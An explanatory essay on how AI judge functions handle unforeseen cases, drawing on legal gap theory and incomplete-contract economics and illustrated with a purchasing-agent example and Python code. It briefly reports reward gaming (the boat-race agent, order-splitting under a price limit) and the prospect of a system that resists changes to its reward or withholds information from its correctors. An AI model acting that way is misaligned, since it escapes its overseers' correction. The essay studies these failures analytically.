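# When an AI specification is silent or wrong about situations its authors did not foresee

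## The judge function, and the difference between silence and error

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Some proposals begin with a specification, a written statement of which outputs are acceptable, in a form a computer can check. The simplest such specification is a judge function, a program that takes an AI system's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable and False otherwise. Engineers can test a system against this function or use it to block bad outputs before they take effect.

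An AI system will encounter situations that the people who wrote its specification did not foresee. Statutes and contracts have the same problem, and legal theorists distinguish rules that leave a case open from rules that settle it badly. This distinction applies well to programs, but a judge function makes the two failures hard to tell apart because it returns True or False either way.

### The definition and the undecidability result

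*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) treats an AI system as a program M that turns an input i into an output o, so that M(i) = o. The input and output are strings of bytes, such as a prompt and a reply for a language model, or sensor readings and motor commands for a robot. The paper defines the judge function J(i, o) as a second program that takes both strings and returns True or False. J must also be non-trivial, which means that it rejects at least one input-output pair and that, for every input, it accepts at least one output.

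A system satisfies J if J(i, M(i)) is True for every input i. The main result is that no program can decide, for every possible AI system, whether that system satisfies J. The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), explains why with an argument by contradiction. Suppose a verifier V takes the code of any system, together with the code of J, and always correctly returns whether the system satisfies J. It is then possible to write a system M′ that contains a copy of V and runs it on the code of M′ itself. If V returns yes, M′ produces a rejected output on an input where J rejects one. If V returns no, M′ produces only outputs that J accepts, and the non-triviality condition guarantees that every input has one. V is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. The formal proof applies Rice's theorem,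 a result in computability theory that no program can answer a non-trivial yes-or-no question about the input-output behaviour of all programs.

Melo and colleagues present this as a restatement of established theorems in the language of AI, and Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, had already used similar reasoning about whether a system would harm humans. The result concerns a test that must work "for every possible AI system", so it doesn't rule out checking a particular one. A neural network that takes inputs of L bits and performs a fixed amount of computation always halts, so an engineer could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and apply J to each output. This makes the question decidable for that network, though the check is infeasible for any realistic L. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems that are certain to halt, or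 passing their outputs through J as a filter. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that such a check covers one fixed system, and that the guarantee may not hold once the system modifies itself.

The proof requires J to be computable and non-trivial, but it doesn't depend on what J contains. It would hold even if J had an arbitrary rule, such as accepting purchase orders only on Tuesdays. Similarly, an engineer who managed to check a halting system on every input would have shown that it satisfies J, and the system would be as good or as bad as J is. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this. They study inner alignment, the question of whether a system implements an objective that someone has already specified, and they assume that J expresses the intended objective correctly. Writing J belongs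 to outer alignment, and they call it "the main difficulty" in any practical use of their filter. Their assumption is harder to defend in situations that nobody foresaw when J was written.

### What J is supposed to match

Saying that J is wrong requires a standard to compare it with. Let J*(i, o), the intended judgment, be the verdict that J's authors would endorse if they considered the case with full information. J is their attempt to write J* down. A false acceptance occurs when J returns True and J* is False, and a false rejection occurs when J returns False and J* is True. J and J* are most likely to agree on the foreseen cases, which are the kinds of input and output that the authors had in mind when they wrote J.

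J* may not exist. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that human intentions do not supply a single fixed target, because people disagree with one another, change their minds over time, and may do so under the influence of the AI systems themselves. This is a serious objection if "the authors" are humanity as a whole. It is much weaker if they are a finance department that wrote three rules about office purchases, because there are few people involved and one can ask them.

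Großmann's other complaint applies even to the finance department. Intentions are easy to reconstruct afterwards, so almost any harm can later be called "unintended". Suppose an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds, and a dangerous pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction appears later. If "full information" included everything that would ever follow, J* would depend on hindsight. Großmann points to negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. The same limit is sensible here, so full information means the facts of the case as they stood when the system produced its output.

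Even so, J* rests on a claim about what people would have decided, which is hard to prove. The legal philosopher Rodríguez (1999), in *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa*, observes that jurists who profess to interpret a legislator's intention often use this difficulty to put forward their own values. He says they can interpret it honestly by reconstructing the legislator's values from the other rules that legislator issued. Sometimes the answer is hardly in dispute. An old law of Bologna imposed the most severe punishment on anyone who shed blood in the streets, and the jurist Pufendorf held that it did not apply to a surgeon who opened the veins of a person who had collapsed there in a fit.

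### Eight kinds of purchase order

In *Normative Systems* (1971), the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin gave a method for finding gaps in a set of rules. As Navarro and Rodríguez describe it in *Legal Indeterminacy* (2014), the method starts from a question about one action and the range of situations in which it can come up. The analyst lists the properties that are relevant under the rules, forms every combination of their presence and absence, and looks up what the rules prescribe for each. Each combination is called a case, so n properties give 2^n cases.

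Their own example comes from Argentine property law. Someone who does not own a house transfers it to a third person, and the true owner wants it back. Under two articles of the old Civil Code, the answer depended on whether the person who transferred the house acted in good faith, whether the recipient did, and whether the recipient gave something in return, which makes eight possible cases. According to Navarro (2018), in *The Uncertain Limits of Law*, lawyers took the articles to require the return of the house in seven of them. The articles gave no answer for the remaining case, in which both people acted in good faith and the recipient paid. One well-known Argentine lawyer held that the recipient could keep the house in that case, and another held that he had to give it back.

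The method works just as well on a specification for an AI system. Imagine a company that lets an AI agent buy supplies. The input is an employee's request together with the company's records, and the output is the order that the agent proposes to send. (Sending no order is always acceptable, which takes care of the non-triviality condition.) The finance department cares about whether the supplier is on its approved list (A), whether the price is at most $500 (P), and whether a manager has signed (M). It writes three rules:

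- Accept the order if A and P.
- Reject the order if not A and not M.
- Reject the order if not P and not M.

| Supplier approved (A) | Price at most $500 (P) | Manager signed (M) | Rule that applies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | A and P | accept |
| yes | yes | no | A and P | accept |
| yes | no | yes | none | unsettled |
| yes | no | no | not P and not M | reject |
| no | yes | yes | none | unsettled |
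| no | yes | no | not A and not M | reject |
| no | no | yes | none | unsettled |
| no | no | no | both rejection rules | reject |

The rules never contradict each other. They accept two cases, reject three and leave three unsettled. A case that no written rule settles is a silent case, which Alchourrón and Bulygin call a normative gap. In all three silent cases here, a manager has signed, and the supplier is unapproved, the price is above $500, or both. The finance department wrote down what happens when a signature is missing, but not what a signature authorizes. Each rule is reasonable when read alone, and the omission shows up only in the full table.

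Whether the rules are silent in this sense depends on which properties are in the table. The table has no column for the colour of the stapler, and that omission does not make the rules incomplete. Navarro argues that a gap in the law can arise only among circumstances that the authority has already picked out as relevant, and that there are unlimited other matters that the law does not regulate and is not meant to regulate. Silence also depends on which set of rules is being examined. A gap in two articles need not be a gap in the whole Civil Code. Similarly, some other company policy may well explain what a manager's signature can authorise, but it helps J only if the people who write J have been given it.

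Rodríguez and Ricardo Caracciolo disagree about whether finding a gap already involves a value judgment. Caracciolo held that calling an unregulated case a gap assumes that the legislator ought to have dealt with it. Rodríguez replies that one can report the absence of a rule as a plain fact about the rules, though he grants that the line between this and a value judgment is very thin. His reply seems right for the purchasing rules, because anyone can confirm the three unsettled rows without holding an opinion about purchasing. They need an opinion only when they have to decide how to fill those rows.

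### The one-dollar trial

Suppose the agent proposes a trial subscription to software. The supplier is on the approved list, and no manager has signed. The price is $1, but the subscription renews automatically at $900 a month. Since A and P both hold, the first rule accepts the order.

The finance department would almost certainly not want this, since under its own rules it rejects an unsigned order above $500, and the first renewal alone exceeds that limit by $400. Rodríguez regards this kind of reconstruction as honest because it relies on the neighbouring rules and not on the interpreter's own taste. J returns True but J* is False, so the order is a false acceptance.

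It is also a wrong case, meaning that a written rule settles it against the intended judgment because the rule ignores a property that matters. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this an axiological gap, and they define it using two senses of "relevant". A property is relevant in the descriptive sense if the rules treat a case that has it differently from an otherwise identical case that lacks it, and relevant in the prescriptive sense if they ought to. Automatic renewal above the price limit is relevant only in the prescriptive sense, because the three rules give the same result with or without it.

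Adding the missing property as a fourth column splits every row of the table in two and gives sixteen cases. Among approved, cheap orders that renew above the limit, the unsigned ones are clearly wrong cases. The signed ones are less clear, because a manager may have agreed to the renewal or may have noticed only the $1. Somebody would probably have to ask to find out what J* is for those orders.

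Silent cases and wrong cases require different kinds of search. Before the agent places any orders, a short program can list every combination of A, P and M and print the ones that no rule covers. This method can't identify the trial subscription as a wrong case, because renewal is not among the properties. Someone has to know that subscriptions exist and that suppliers price them this way. There are endlessly many other properties, nearly all as harmless as the colour of the stapler, and nothing in the table marks the few that matter.

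A verdict can also be bad when no property is missing. Rodríguez notes that an authority may consider every relevant circumstance and still attach an unjust solution to the case, which is a defect in the rules but not a gap. If a programmer types 5000 where the finance department wrote 500, J will wrongly accept expensive orders even though the table includes price. If an employee thinks the $500 limit is too low, there is no error relative to J*, because J* is the authors' judgment and not the employee's.

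Courts have had a motive to blur these distinctions. In 1927 a German court tried a doctor who had performed an abortion to save the life of a woman whom the pregnancy had made suicidal. The criminal code punished abortion without exception. The court held that the code contained a gap, filled it by stretching an article on necessity, and acquitted him. In Rodríguez's account, Alchourrón and Bulygin deny that the code was silent. On their view, the code clearly prohibited the abortion, and the court thought this unjust because the code made no allowance for a circumstance that mattered. The label matters in practice because many people who would trust a judge, or an AI system, to add a rule where none applies would hesitate to let it set aside a rule that does.

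Guastini (2020), in *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin*, argues that one cannot draw this distinction independently of interpretation, because a gap that is normative on one reading of a rule can be axiological on another. The trial subscription's category, for example, depends on what "price" means. If it means the amount due today, the order costs $1 and the first rule accepts it. If it means everything the company commits itself to pay, the order exceeds $500, and the third rule correctly rejects it when no manager has signed. With a signature, the same order is a silent case on this second reading. In a program, however, somebody has already chosen the meaning. If the code takes the price from the field that holds today's charge, it gets 1.00, and the trial is a wrong case relative to that code.

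### Why J cannot be silent

The three rules leave three cases open, but J must still return True or False for each of them because it is a total function, one that returns a value for every input it can receive. Whoever turns the rules into code must therefore choose a verdict for these cases, whether or not the finance department ever decided on one.

A programmer might write J as "return A and P". This strict version accepts the two cases that the rules accept and rejects everything else. Another programmer might write "return True unless a rejection rule applies". This lenient version rejects the three cases that the rules reject and accepts everything else. Both programs implement the rules. They agree on the five cases the rules settle and disagree on all three cases where the rules are silent. For example, the lenient version accepts an order for a $600 chair from an approved supplier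 with a manager's signature, and the strict version rejects it.

Other programs fit the rules equally well. "Return A and (P or M)" allows a high price with a signature but never an unapproved supplier, which a finance department might prefer. Since each of the three silent cases can have either output, 2³ = 8 functions satisfy every written rule, and with k silent cases there are 2^k. The sixteen-case table has six silent cases, so 64 functions satisfy the same three rules.

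Testing against the written rules cannot single out one of these functions, because the rules give verdicts for only five of the eight cases, and all eight functions match those verdicts. Reading the strict version does not help much either. "A and P" looks like a faithful copy of the first rule, and no choice about signatures appears in any line, although the program does not use M at all.

Legal theorists have had a version of this argument about permission. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist, denied that law has gaps, arguing that the law permits whatever it does not prohibit. Alchourrón and Bulygin answered, as Rodríguez recounts, that "permitted" can mean either that some rule permits the action or only that no rule prohibits it. Kelsen's principle is trivially true in the second, weaker sense, but that does not remove the gaps. In the stronger sense, it is true only if the legal system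 contains a rule permitting everything not prohibited, which a legislature may or may not have enacted.

The lenient version of J returns True in both senses. For a $40 box of paper from an approved supplier, True means that a rule accepts the order, while for the $600 chair it means only that no rule rejects it. The strict version similarly returns False both for an order that a rule rejects and for one that no rule mentions. Anyone who later reads the log of verdicts can't tell from the verdict alone which case occurred. The instruction to return True when nothing else applies is itself a rule of the kind that Kelsen's principle needs in its stronger sense, but a programmer may have added it only because the function had to return something.

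## What the theory of incomplete contracts explains

A programmer who codes the purchasing rules has to choose verdicts for cases that the finance department never settled. People who draft contracts routinely leave such cases open, and economists and legal scholars have explained much about why they do so and how the contracts work anyway. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to AI. The paper is about reward functions, but most of its argument also holds for a judge function.

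### Rewards, contracts and verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns by trial and error to collect high numbers. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score well by circling around the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

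Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the designer to what economists call a principal, someone who gets an agent to act for them. Ideally, the two would sign a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. This would align the agent's incentives with the principal's goals, but real contracts are incomplete. Even a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits exceptions the parties intend, such as no delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop and no payment if the peas are rotten.

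Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same is true of rewards. They call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and say designers should therefore look for the best incomplete reward, much as economists look for the best incomplete contract. They pair the causes of incomplete contracts with the causes of misspecified rewards, and the last column of this table extends their pairs to a judge function.

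| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified | Why a judge function has gaps or errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Designers overlook side effects | Authors overlook a kind of input or output |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly | Another clause costs more than it saves |
| Parties cannot describe a fact, or a court cannot verify it | No known technique can learn the reward | The fact is missing from i and o, or nobody can write a test for it |
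| Parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | Authors plan to revise J |
| Parties expect a third party to settle disputes | Designers expect a third party to complete the reward | Authors expect a reviewer to handle some cases |
| Parties withhold information or terms for strategic reasons | Designers hide information from the learner, or the system protects its current reward | Authors keep a check out of J so that the system cannot learn to pass it |

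*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) restates the analogy for large language models in a way that makes this extension easy. It defines a contract as a pair (a, r), where a is the model's action and r is a reward function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. J takes the same inputs and returns True or False, so it is a reward function with only two values.

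Because J can only accept or reject, a designer who is unsure how much a side effect matters can't use it to attach a moderate penalty. But a system also gains nothing by making an accepted output more acceptable, so J alone doesn't push it to extremes as the points total did in the boat race. That push returns if the system has another objective, such as low prices, because it will then search all the outputs J accepts for the one that does best on that objective. Such a search would turn up the one-dollar trial subscription.

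The row about verification applies especially strongly to AI specifications, because a court can call witnesses but J's only evidence is i and o. If a fire destroyed the supplier's warehouse this morning and the company's records don't show it yet, two orders with identical i and o can deserve different verdicts, and no rule about i and o can separate them. J needs more data to tell them apart, which better drafting can't provide.

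The strategic row fits least well. A person may avoid mentioning a risk during negotiations because doing so would reveal something valuable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield grant that designers and machines don't bargain in this way, but they think a conflict of interest can still arise. When a system acts on a reward that differs from what people want, the action that earns the most reward may be bad for people, even if the system is incapable of elaborate scheming.

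*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2018 work as "mostly a conceptual framework", which seems fair, since they borrow their formal results from economics and offer their central claim about AI as a conjecture. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) takes the approach further by modeling the designer as a principal and the AI system as an agent in conflict with that principal because it pursues an incomplete proxy for the designer's goals. The paper uses this model to justify limiting the system's impact and letting it keep learning the reward from people.

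### Which clauses are worth writing

Some gaps in contracts exist because closing them would cost too much. Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, derive incompleteness from the cost of describing circumstances and conduct. They distinguish two forms: discretion, where the contract doesn't specify the parties' conduct in enough detail, and rigidity, where the parties' duties don't vary enough with circumstances.

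*Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) illustrates its contract language with the example of an airport guard. The parties can write simple sentences about the world, such as "the passenger has a moustache" and "the passenger's bag is red", and about conduct, such as "check the passenger's passport" and "search the passenger's bag". A more detailed contract costs more to write. The principal wants the guard to check passports only for passengers with moustaches, and to search only red bags.

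To save money, the principal could drop the sentence about moustaches and write "check every passport". This is a rigid clause, and it makes the guard check clean-shaven passengers too, which the principal doesn't want. The principal could also leave passports out of the contract, which gives the guard discretion. Discretion hurts the principal in this model, because the guard always wants the opposite of what the principal wants.

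Rigidity corresponds fairly closely to a wrong case, since the clause about passports doesn't account for moustaches. Discretion corresponds more loosely to a silent case, because it leaves a choice of conduct to the agent, which the parties may want. If J accepts any of thirty staplers, the purchasing agent has discretion over which one to buy, but there is no silent case.

Another difference, which affects both pairs, is that the parties in the model know about moustaches and leave them out on purpose, whereas the finance department never thought of trial subscriptions. Writing costs explain why foreseen cases are omitted. A drafting budget of any size would have produced a clause about trial subscriptions only if somebody had spent part of it looking for unforeseen cases.

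A clause for a foreseen case is worth writing if it saves more than it costs. Suppose a situation arises in 0.1% of 10,000 orders, and each wrong verdict costs $50. Without a clause to prevent these errors, the department loses $500 on 10 orders. If the clause costs $2,000 to write and test, a sensible department leaves it out and saves $1,500. At the same rate and cost per error, the clause saves more than it costs only above 40,000 orders. J is software, though, so ten similar companies could share it. Together they would place 100,000 orders and lose $5,000 without the clause, so it would be worth writing.

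J is incomplete in this example, but nobody has made a mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that whether an omission from a specification is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. If the omitted situation arose only once in 10,000 orders but cost $1 million, the $2,000 clause would be well worth adding.

The 0.1% may not hold, however, because it presumably comes from a period when people placed the orders and nobody was looking for loopholes. If an AI agent's objective happens to favour these orders, it could place more of them because J accepts them. At 5% there would be 500 of them, and the loss would be $25,000. Contract theorists know this problem from human agents who adjust their behaviour to the terms they sign, but an automated search over possible orders may find the profitable gap much sooner.

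Extra clauses can also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about agents with several tasks, only some of which can be measured. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better even though scores are easy to measure. A judge function can have the same effect. A $500 limit on each order gives the agent a reason to split a $900 purchase into two orders of $450, and the company no longer sees the purchase as a whole.

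Bolton's *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts* quotes a related warning from the economist Benjamin Klein: each added term makes it more likely that a court will rigidly enforce an imperfect one, because courts have limited discretion over unambiguous written terms. J always applies every term rigidly.

### Whether a complete specification could exist

The cost of writing a contract doesn't settle whether someone with unlimited money and patience could write a complete one. Anderlini and Felli (1994), in *Incomplete written contracts*, observe that an enforceable contract usually has to be formal and written, so they model it as an algorithm, a mechanical procedure that computes the outcome from the state of the world. J satisfies this requirement by definition.

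Anderlini and Felli find that requiring contracts to be algorithmic isn't enough to make them incomplete, even though there are functions that no algorithm computes. If the process by which the parties select their contract must also be algorithmic, the best contract they arrive at is incomplete.

Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003), in *Undescribable Contingencies*, explain why requiring a contract to be finite loses so little value by itself. There are only countably many finite contracts but uncountably many conceivable agreements, so the parties cannot write most agreements down. But if the states form a continuum and the parties' utilities vary continuously with the outcome, a finite contract can come as close as they like to the value of the agreement they want. If a payment should vary smoothly with temperature, for example, they can list a payment for each degree, then for each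 tenth of a degree, and so on until the remaining loss is negligible.

Al-Najjar and colleagues modeled situations that people can recognize but cannot define in advance. For example, the American judge Potter Stewart could not define the pornography he thought the state could ban, but wrote in 1964 that he knew it when he saw it. Their model contains an event Z whose probability stays the same whatever finite description A one learns, so μ(Z|A) = μ(Z). No written clause therefore helps to predict Z, and two people who want to insure each other against it can do no better than to go without insurance.

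This result depends on two unusual assumptions. The states of the world form a countable list, and the probabilities violate countable additivity, the standard rule that the probability of a list of separate events is the sum of their individual probabilities. In the model, each state has probability zero, yet the whole list has probability one. The paper shows that any model with the desired properties must have both features. It also notes that a reader who rejects these features should conclude that there is no formal notion of an event too complex for a rich language to describe.

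A similar conclusion follows more directly for a judge function. If i and o contain all the facts that matter and their length is limited, there are finitely many pairs, and a table with the intended verdict for each pair is a program. So a J that agrees with J* everywhere exists. It is hard to find because no group of authors can consider even a tiny share of the pairs. Anderlini and Felli similarly get incompleteness only after limiting how people choose the contract.

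A useful J has to be much shorter than the table. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) treats a formal specification as a program that checks other programs, and reports a conjecture that many tasks have no specification shorter than a million lines of code. If the conjecture is true, it is a good reason to expect gaps in anything a finance department writes, but it doesn't rule out a complete specification, because it only concerns length.

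In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) argues that nobody can completely specify harm for an AI system if harm has a standard outside the specification. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain one is about O, the true classification of a case as harmful or not, before looking at the specification. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification's content, I, removes. Young's theorem is that I(O;I) < H(O), so some uncertainty always remains.

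In the proof sketch, O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would determine O fully, which would require I(O;I) = H(O). That equality contradicts the first claim, so the inequality is strict.

The opening step, that O contains information the specification lacks, assumes the theorem. By definition, H(O) − I(O;I) is the uncertainty about O that remains once one knows I, so the step already means that this remainder is above zero, which is the theorem. Young supports the step by arguing that a system cannot contain perfect information about something external to itself, as a map cannot contain everything about its territory, but people often copy external information perfectly. Suppose the finance department settles its three open cases and ends up accepting four kinds of order and rejecting four, all equally common.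 The department's judgment is external to the program, and H(O) is 1 bit. A programmer who copies the table gets a specification that contains the full 1 bit.

Young separately argues from ambiguity, since "harm" means different things to different people. Young measures this with "semantic entropy" and argues that when it is above zero, H(O) is also above zero, which makes perfect alignment impossible. This doesn't follow either, because the result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, yet an accurate record captures all of it. Young presents this part as a conjecture and concedes that one could challenge the proof's assumptions about formal systems and external reference.

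Ambiguity is still an obstacle where people disagree about what J* is, and the warehouse fire shows how a specification can lack information it needs. Whether either problem arises depends on the case. A proof that every specification of harm is incomplete would have to show that information is always missing, on some basis other than the word "external".

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is more careful in this respect. It states conditions under which any safe reward function must share at least a certain amount of information with the true one. That minimum depends on how safe the result has to be and how reliably an agent could bring about a given outcome. One condition is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Knowing how people value a thousand outcomes would then not help predict how they value the next one,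 and rules could not generalise. Real judgments are usually more orderly than this. Somebody who objects to a $900 renewal will probably object to a $950 one, so the bound may greatly overstate how much information a purchasing specification needs.

### Contracts about payoffs

Economists have also questioned whether failing to foresee events does any harm. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, observe that the parties to a contract ultimately care about their payoffs. Parties who can't describe future events in physical terms can still write a contract about payoffs now and fill in the physical details once they know them.

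Suppose a buyer needs a machine part that engineers will design next year. Nobody can describe the part yet, but the parties expect two feasible designs, one worth $100,000 to the buyer and costing the seller $60,000, and the other worth $70,000 and costing $50,000. They can agree now to trade "the design worth $100,000" for $80,000, and identify that design next year.

A court can't see what a design is worth to the buyer, so each party may be tempted to lie about which design the contract means. Maskin and Tirole therefore add a mechanism, a procedure in which the parties make claims or propose actions after they learn the facts. Its rules make honesty the best strategy. They prove that, with a suitable mechanism, parties who cannot describe the future do as well as parties who can.

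The theorem assumes that the parties can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs, that both learn the true state afterwards, and that a court can verify whether a proposed action was feasible. The best contract must also be "welfare-neutral", meaning it gives the parties the same utilities in any two states that differ only in details irrelevant to their preferences. Many standard models satisfy this, but the textbook case of a principal who pays an agent according to profit does not. Finally, the parties must either be able to commit not to renegotiate or be risk-averse. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) defends the version with renegotiation and risk-averse parties.

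Maskin and Tirole accept that transaction costs matter in practice. They criticize economists' habit of assuming that people can't describe the future but can calculate its payoffs perfectly. Tirole (1999) discusses the same tension in a survey of the field. Oliver Hart and John Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model that they say gives incompleteness a rigorous basis.

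The theorem weakens the argument that an agreement must turn out badly if nobody foresaw what happened. It offers little help to a judge function that uses only i and o, because the contract relies on people reporting what they know after the event. J would need a third argument, J(i, o, m), where m is a message about what the order is worth to the company. The finance department would not have to foresee trial subscriptions, but somebody would have to understand each strange order when it came up and have a reason to report honestly. The department would also need to assign probabilities to its possible payoffs in advance. That is plausible for office supplies, but much less so for a system whose worst possible outcome nobody has imagined.

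### How contracts get completed

In practice, people rarely use elaborate mechanisms and instead rely on law and custom to fill the gaps in their contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016). A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When it starts work in a real room, a vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over.

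A human worker whose contract pays only for boxes will walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but it includes an implied term, an obligation added by a court or by custom. If she breaks the vase, she may owe money for it, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed. She knows this without discussing vases with anyone, because she can predict how other people would judge her.

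Adding the rule "never break a vase" would not be enough. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, in which case nobody cares about the vase. They then imagine that the vase is sacred, and that the patients themselves believe its destruction would anger the gods and slow their recovery. The right answer depends on the community, so they propose building systems that can predict what a community would judge wrongful and count such a judgment against an action. They think this differs from learning one person's preferences, since norms arise from how a group behaves.

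The law of agency takes a similar approach to vague instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that agency law has rules about what authority an instruction reasonably implies, and penalties for agents who misbehave. The paper also warns against treating AI systems as equivalent to human agents.

Designers of a judge function have to decide where to put this common sense. If the robot has it and J only filters the robot's proposals, the vase is safe even though J would have accepted breaking it. If engineers train the robot to find the fastest route that J accepts, the robot breaks the vase. For J itself to contain the implied term, i must show the vase, o must reveal the collision, and J must include a component that predicts how people would judge the collision. That component would be far more complicated than the short list of rules that made a judge function attractive.

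Contract law also has default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), distinguish two ways of choosing them. A majoritarian default is the term that most parties would have wanted, which saves them the trouble of writing it. A penalty default is a term that at least one party dislikes, chosen to make that party reveal information by asking for a different one. American sales law has examples of both. A court can supply a reasonable price if a contract for goods omits one, but it generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity, because the parties can state a quantity far more easily than a court can guess it.

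To have majoritarian defaults, J needs evidence of what many authors want in each type of case. Someone could gather this for ordinary office purchases, but there would be little of it for anything new. A penalty default works only if someone has the missing information, is harmed by the default verdict and can get J changed. An employee whose chair never arrives will explain why she needs it. The AI agent that proposed the order has no comparable motive unless its training supplies one. A penalty default also doesn't encourage anyone to write a clause for a case they haven't thought of.

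Another solution is to specify who will decide what the contract leaves open. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters because it gives an asset's owner this authority, called a residual control right. In their theory, the right should go to the party whose uncontractible decisions have the larger effect on the joint value, which sometimes means selling the firm to the agent.

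Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret a sale to an AI system as a reward tied to the results of the whole enterprise. They suggest that a social network's photo-tagging system might also be rewarded for the size of the network, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad press. They point to Google's photo software, which labelled Black people as gorillas, an error that probably hurt the company on all such measures. Broader measures would give a system some incentive to avoid errors nobody listed, but they are also proxies, and a company can prosper while doing things its customers would condemn if they knew.

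The finance department would more likely keep the residual right and assign it to a manager. J would then need a third verdict for unsettled cases, and the manager would need information about them. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to decide in practice. A manager who sees only a supplier's name and "$1.00" has formal authority over the trial subscription but very little real authority.

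Parties can also leave a contract incomplete and change it later. Battigalli and Maggi's 2008 model compares a detailed clause written once with simple clauses that the parties rewrite as circumstances change. The detailed clause is better when describing the circumstances costs little compared with describing the required conduct repeatedly. When the relative cost is intermediate, the parties may start with a simple clause and replace it with a detailed one later. Long-term supply contracts in the American natural gas industry grew more detailed in this way.

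Software teams already work this way. Renegotiating J in this sense requires an author with the power to amend it, a way to report bad verdicts to that author, and a record of which version applied to which order. *The Specification Trap* (2025) strengthens the case for revision because it attributes the weakness of specifications to their being closed and doesn't object to specification as such. J is easier to revise than a contract in one respect, since its authors don't need a counterparty's consent. But revision doesn't prevent the first bad verdict, which may matter most if the harm is irreversible.

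Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that more capable systems may be harder to correct. In economic models, the original contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over a new one, and the agent may demand payment for agreeing to the change. Similarly, an AI system that pursues its current reward strategically might resist a change to that reward or withhold information from the people making the change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system designed to be uncertain about its reward might value human corrections, but say the results are mainly theoretical.

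Finally, the parties may leave a term open because they expect a court to settle it with better information than they have. The nearest equivalent for J is an appeal. A reviewer would need a full record of what the system received and did, the authority to overturn J's verdict, and a way to apply the ruling to later cases. A court usually rules after the damage is done, whereas J has to give its verdict before the order goes out. A court can also order the worker to pay for the vase, but the robot has no money, so its owner or maker will have to pay.

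### What stands behind a program

Much of what courts do for contracts happens without a trial. The worker walks around the vase because she expects a certain response if she doesn't, and her employer can hire her on a one-line contract because he expects the same response. Both know about the same customs and courts, and each knows that the other does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that such a contract doesn't arise between two people who have always lived alone on a desert island.

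A judge function is much closer to the desert island. Neither purchasing customs nor the prospect of a lawsuit affects how the code "return A and P" runs. The finance department may have unwritten expectations that every employee would recognize, but J contains only those that somebody put into it.

A large language model is less isolated because it is trained on a great deal of human writing. Stańczak and colleagues note that it absorbs many signals about norms and values in training, although they consider the rules that govern particular contexts underexplored. Such a model might well avoid the vase without any instruction about vases. But if engineers use J to decide which of the model's outputs take effect, J will still accept a broken vase unless its authors give it access to the model's judgment, a human reviewer or some other source of the missing terms.

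## What an explicit predicate does with an input nobody foresaw

A predicate is a function that returns True or False, and it is explicit if somebody wrote out its conditions by hand. The purchasing rules become an explicit predicate once a programmer has coded them. When an order arrives that the finance department never foresaw, the code processes it the same way it processes an order for a box of paper. It reads a few values from the order, compares them with the rules, combines the results and returns True or False. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the output will still look normal.

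### Six strange orders

With all three rules written out in Python, the strict version of J, which rejects every order that no rule accepts, might look like this:

```python
def J(i, o):
    try:
        price = o.total
        approved = all(s in i.approved_list for s in o.suppliers)
        signed = i.signature is not None
        if approved and price <= 500:
            return True
        if not approved and not signed:
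            return False
        if price > 500 and not signed:
            return False
        return False      # no rule applied
    except Exception:
        return False      # something went wrong
```

Some orders combine goods from two suppliers, so the programmer used `all`, which returns True if every supplier in the order is on the approved list. The last two lines catch any error that would otherwise stop the program.

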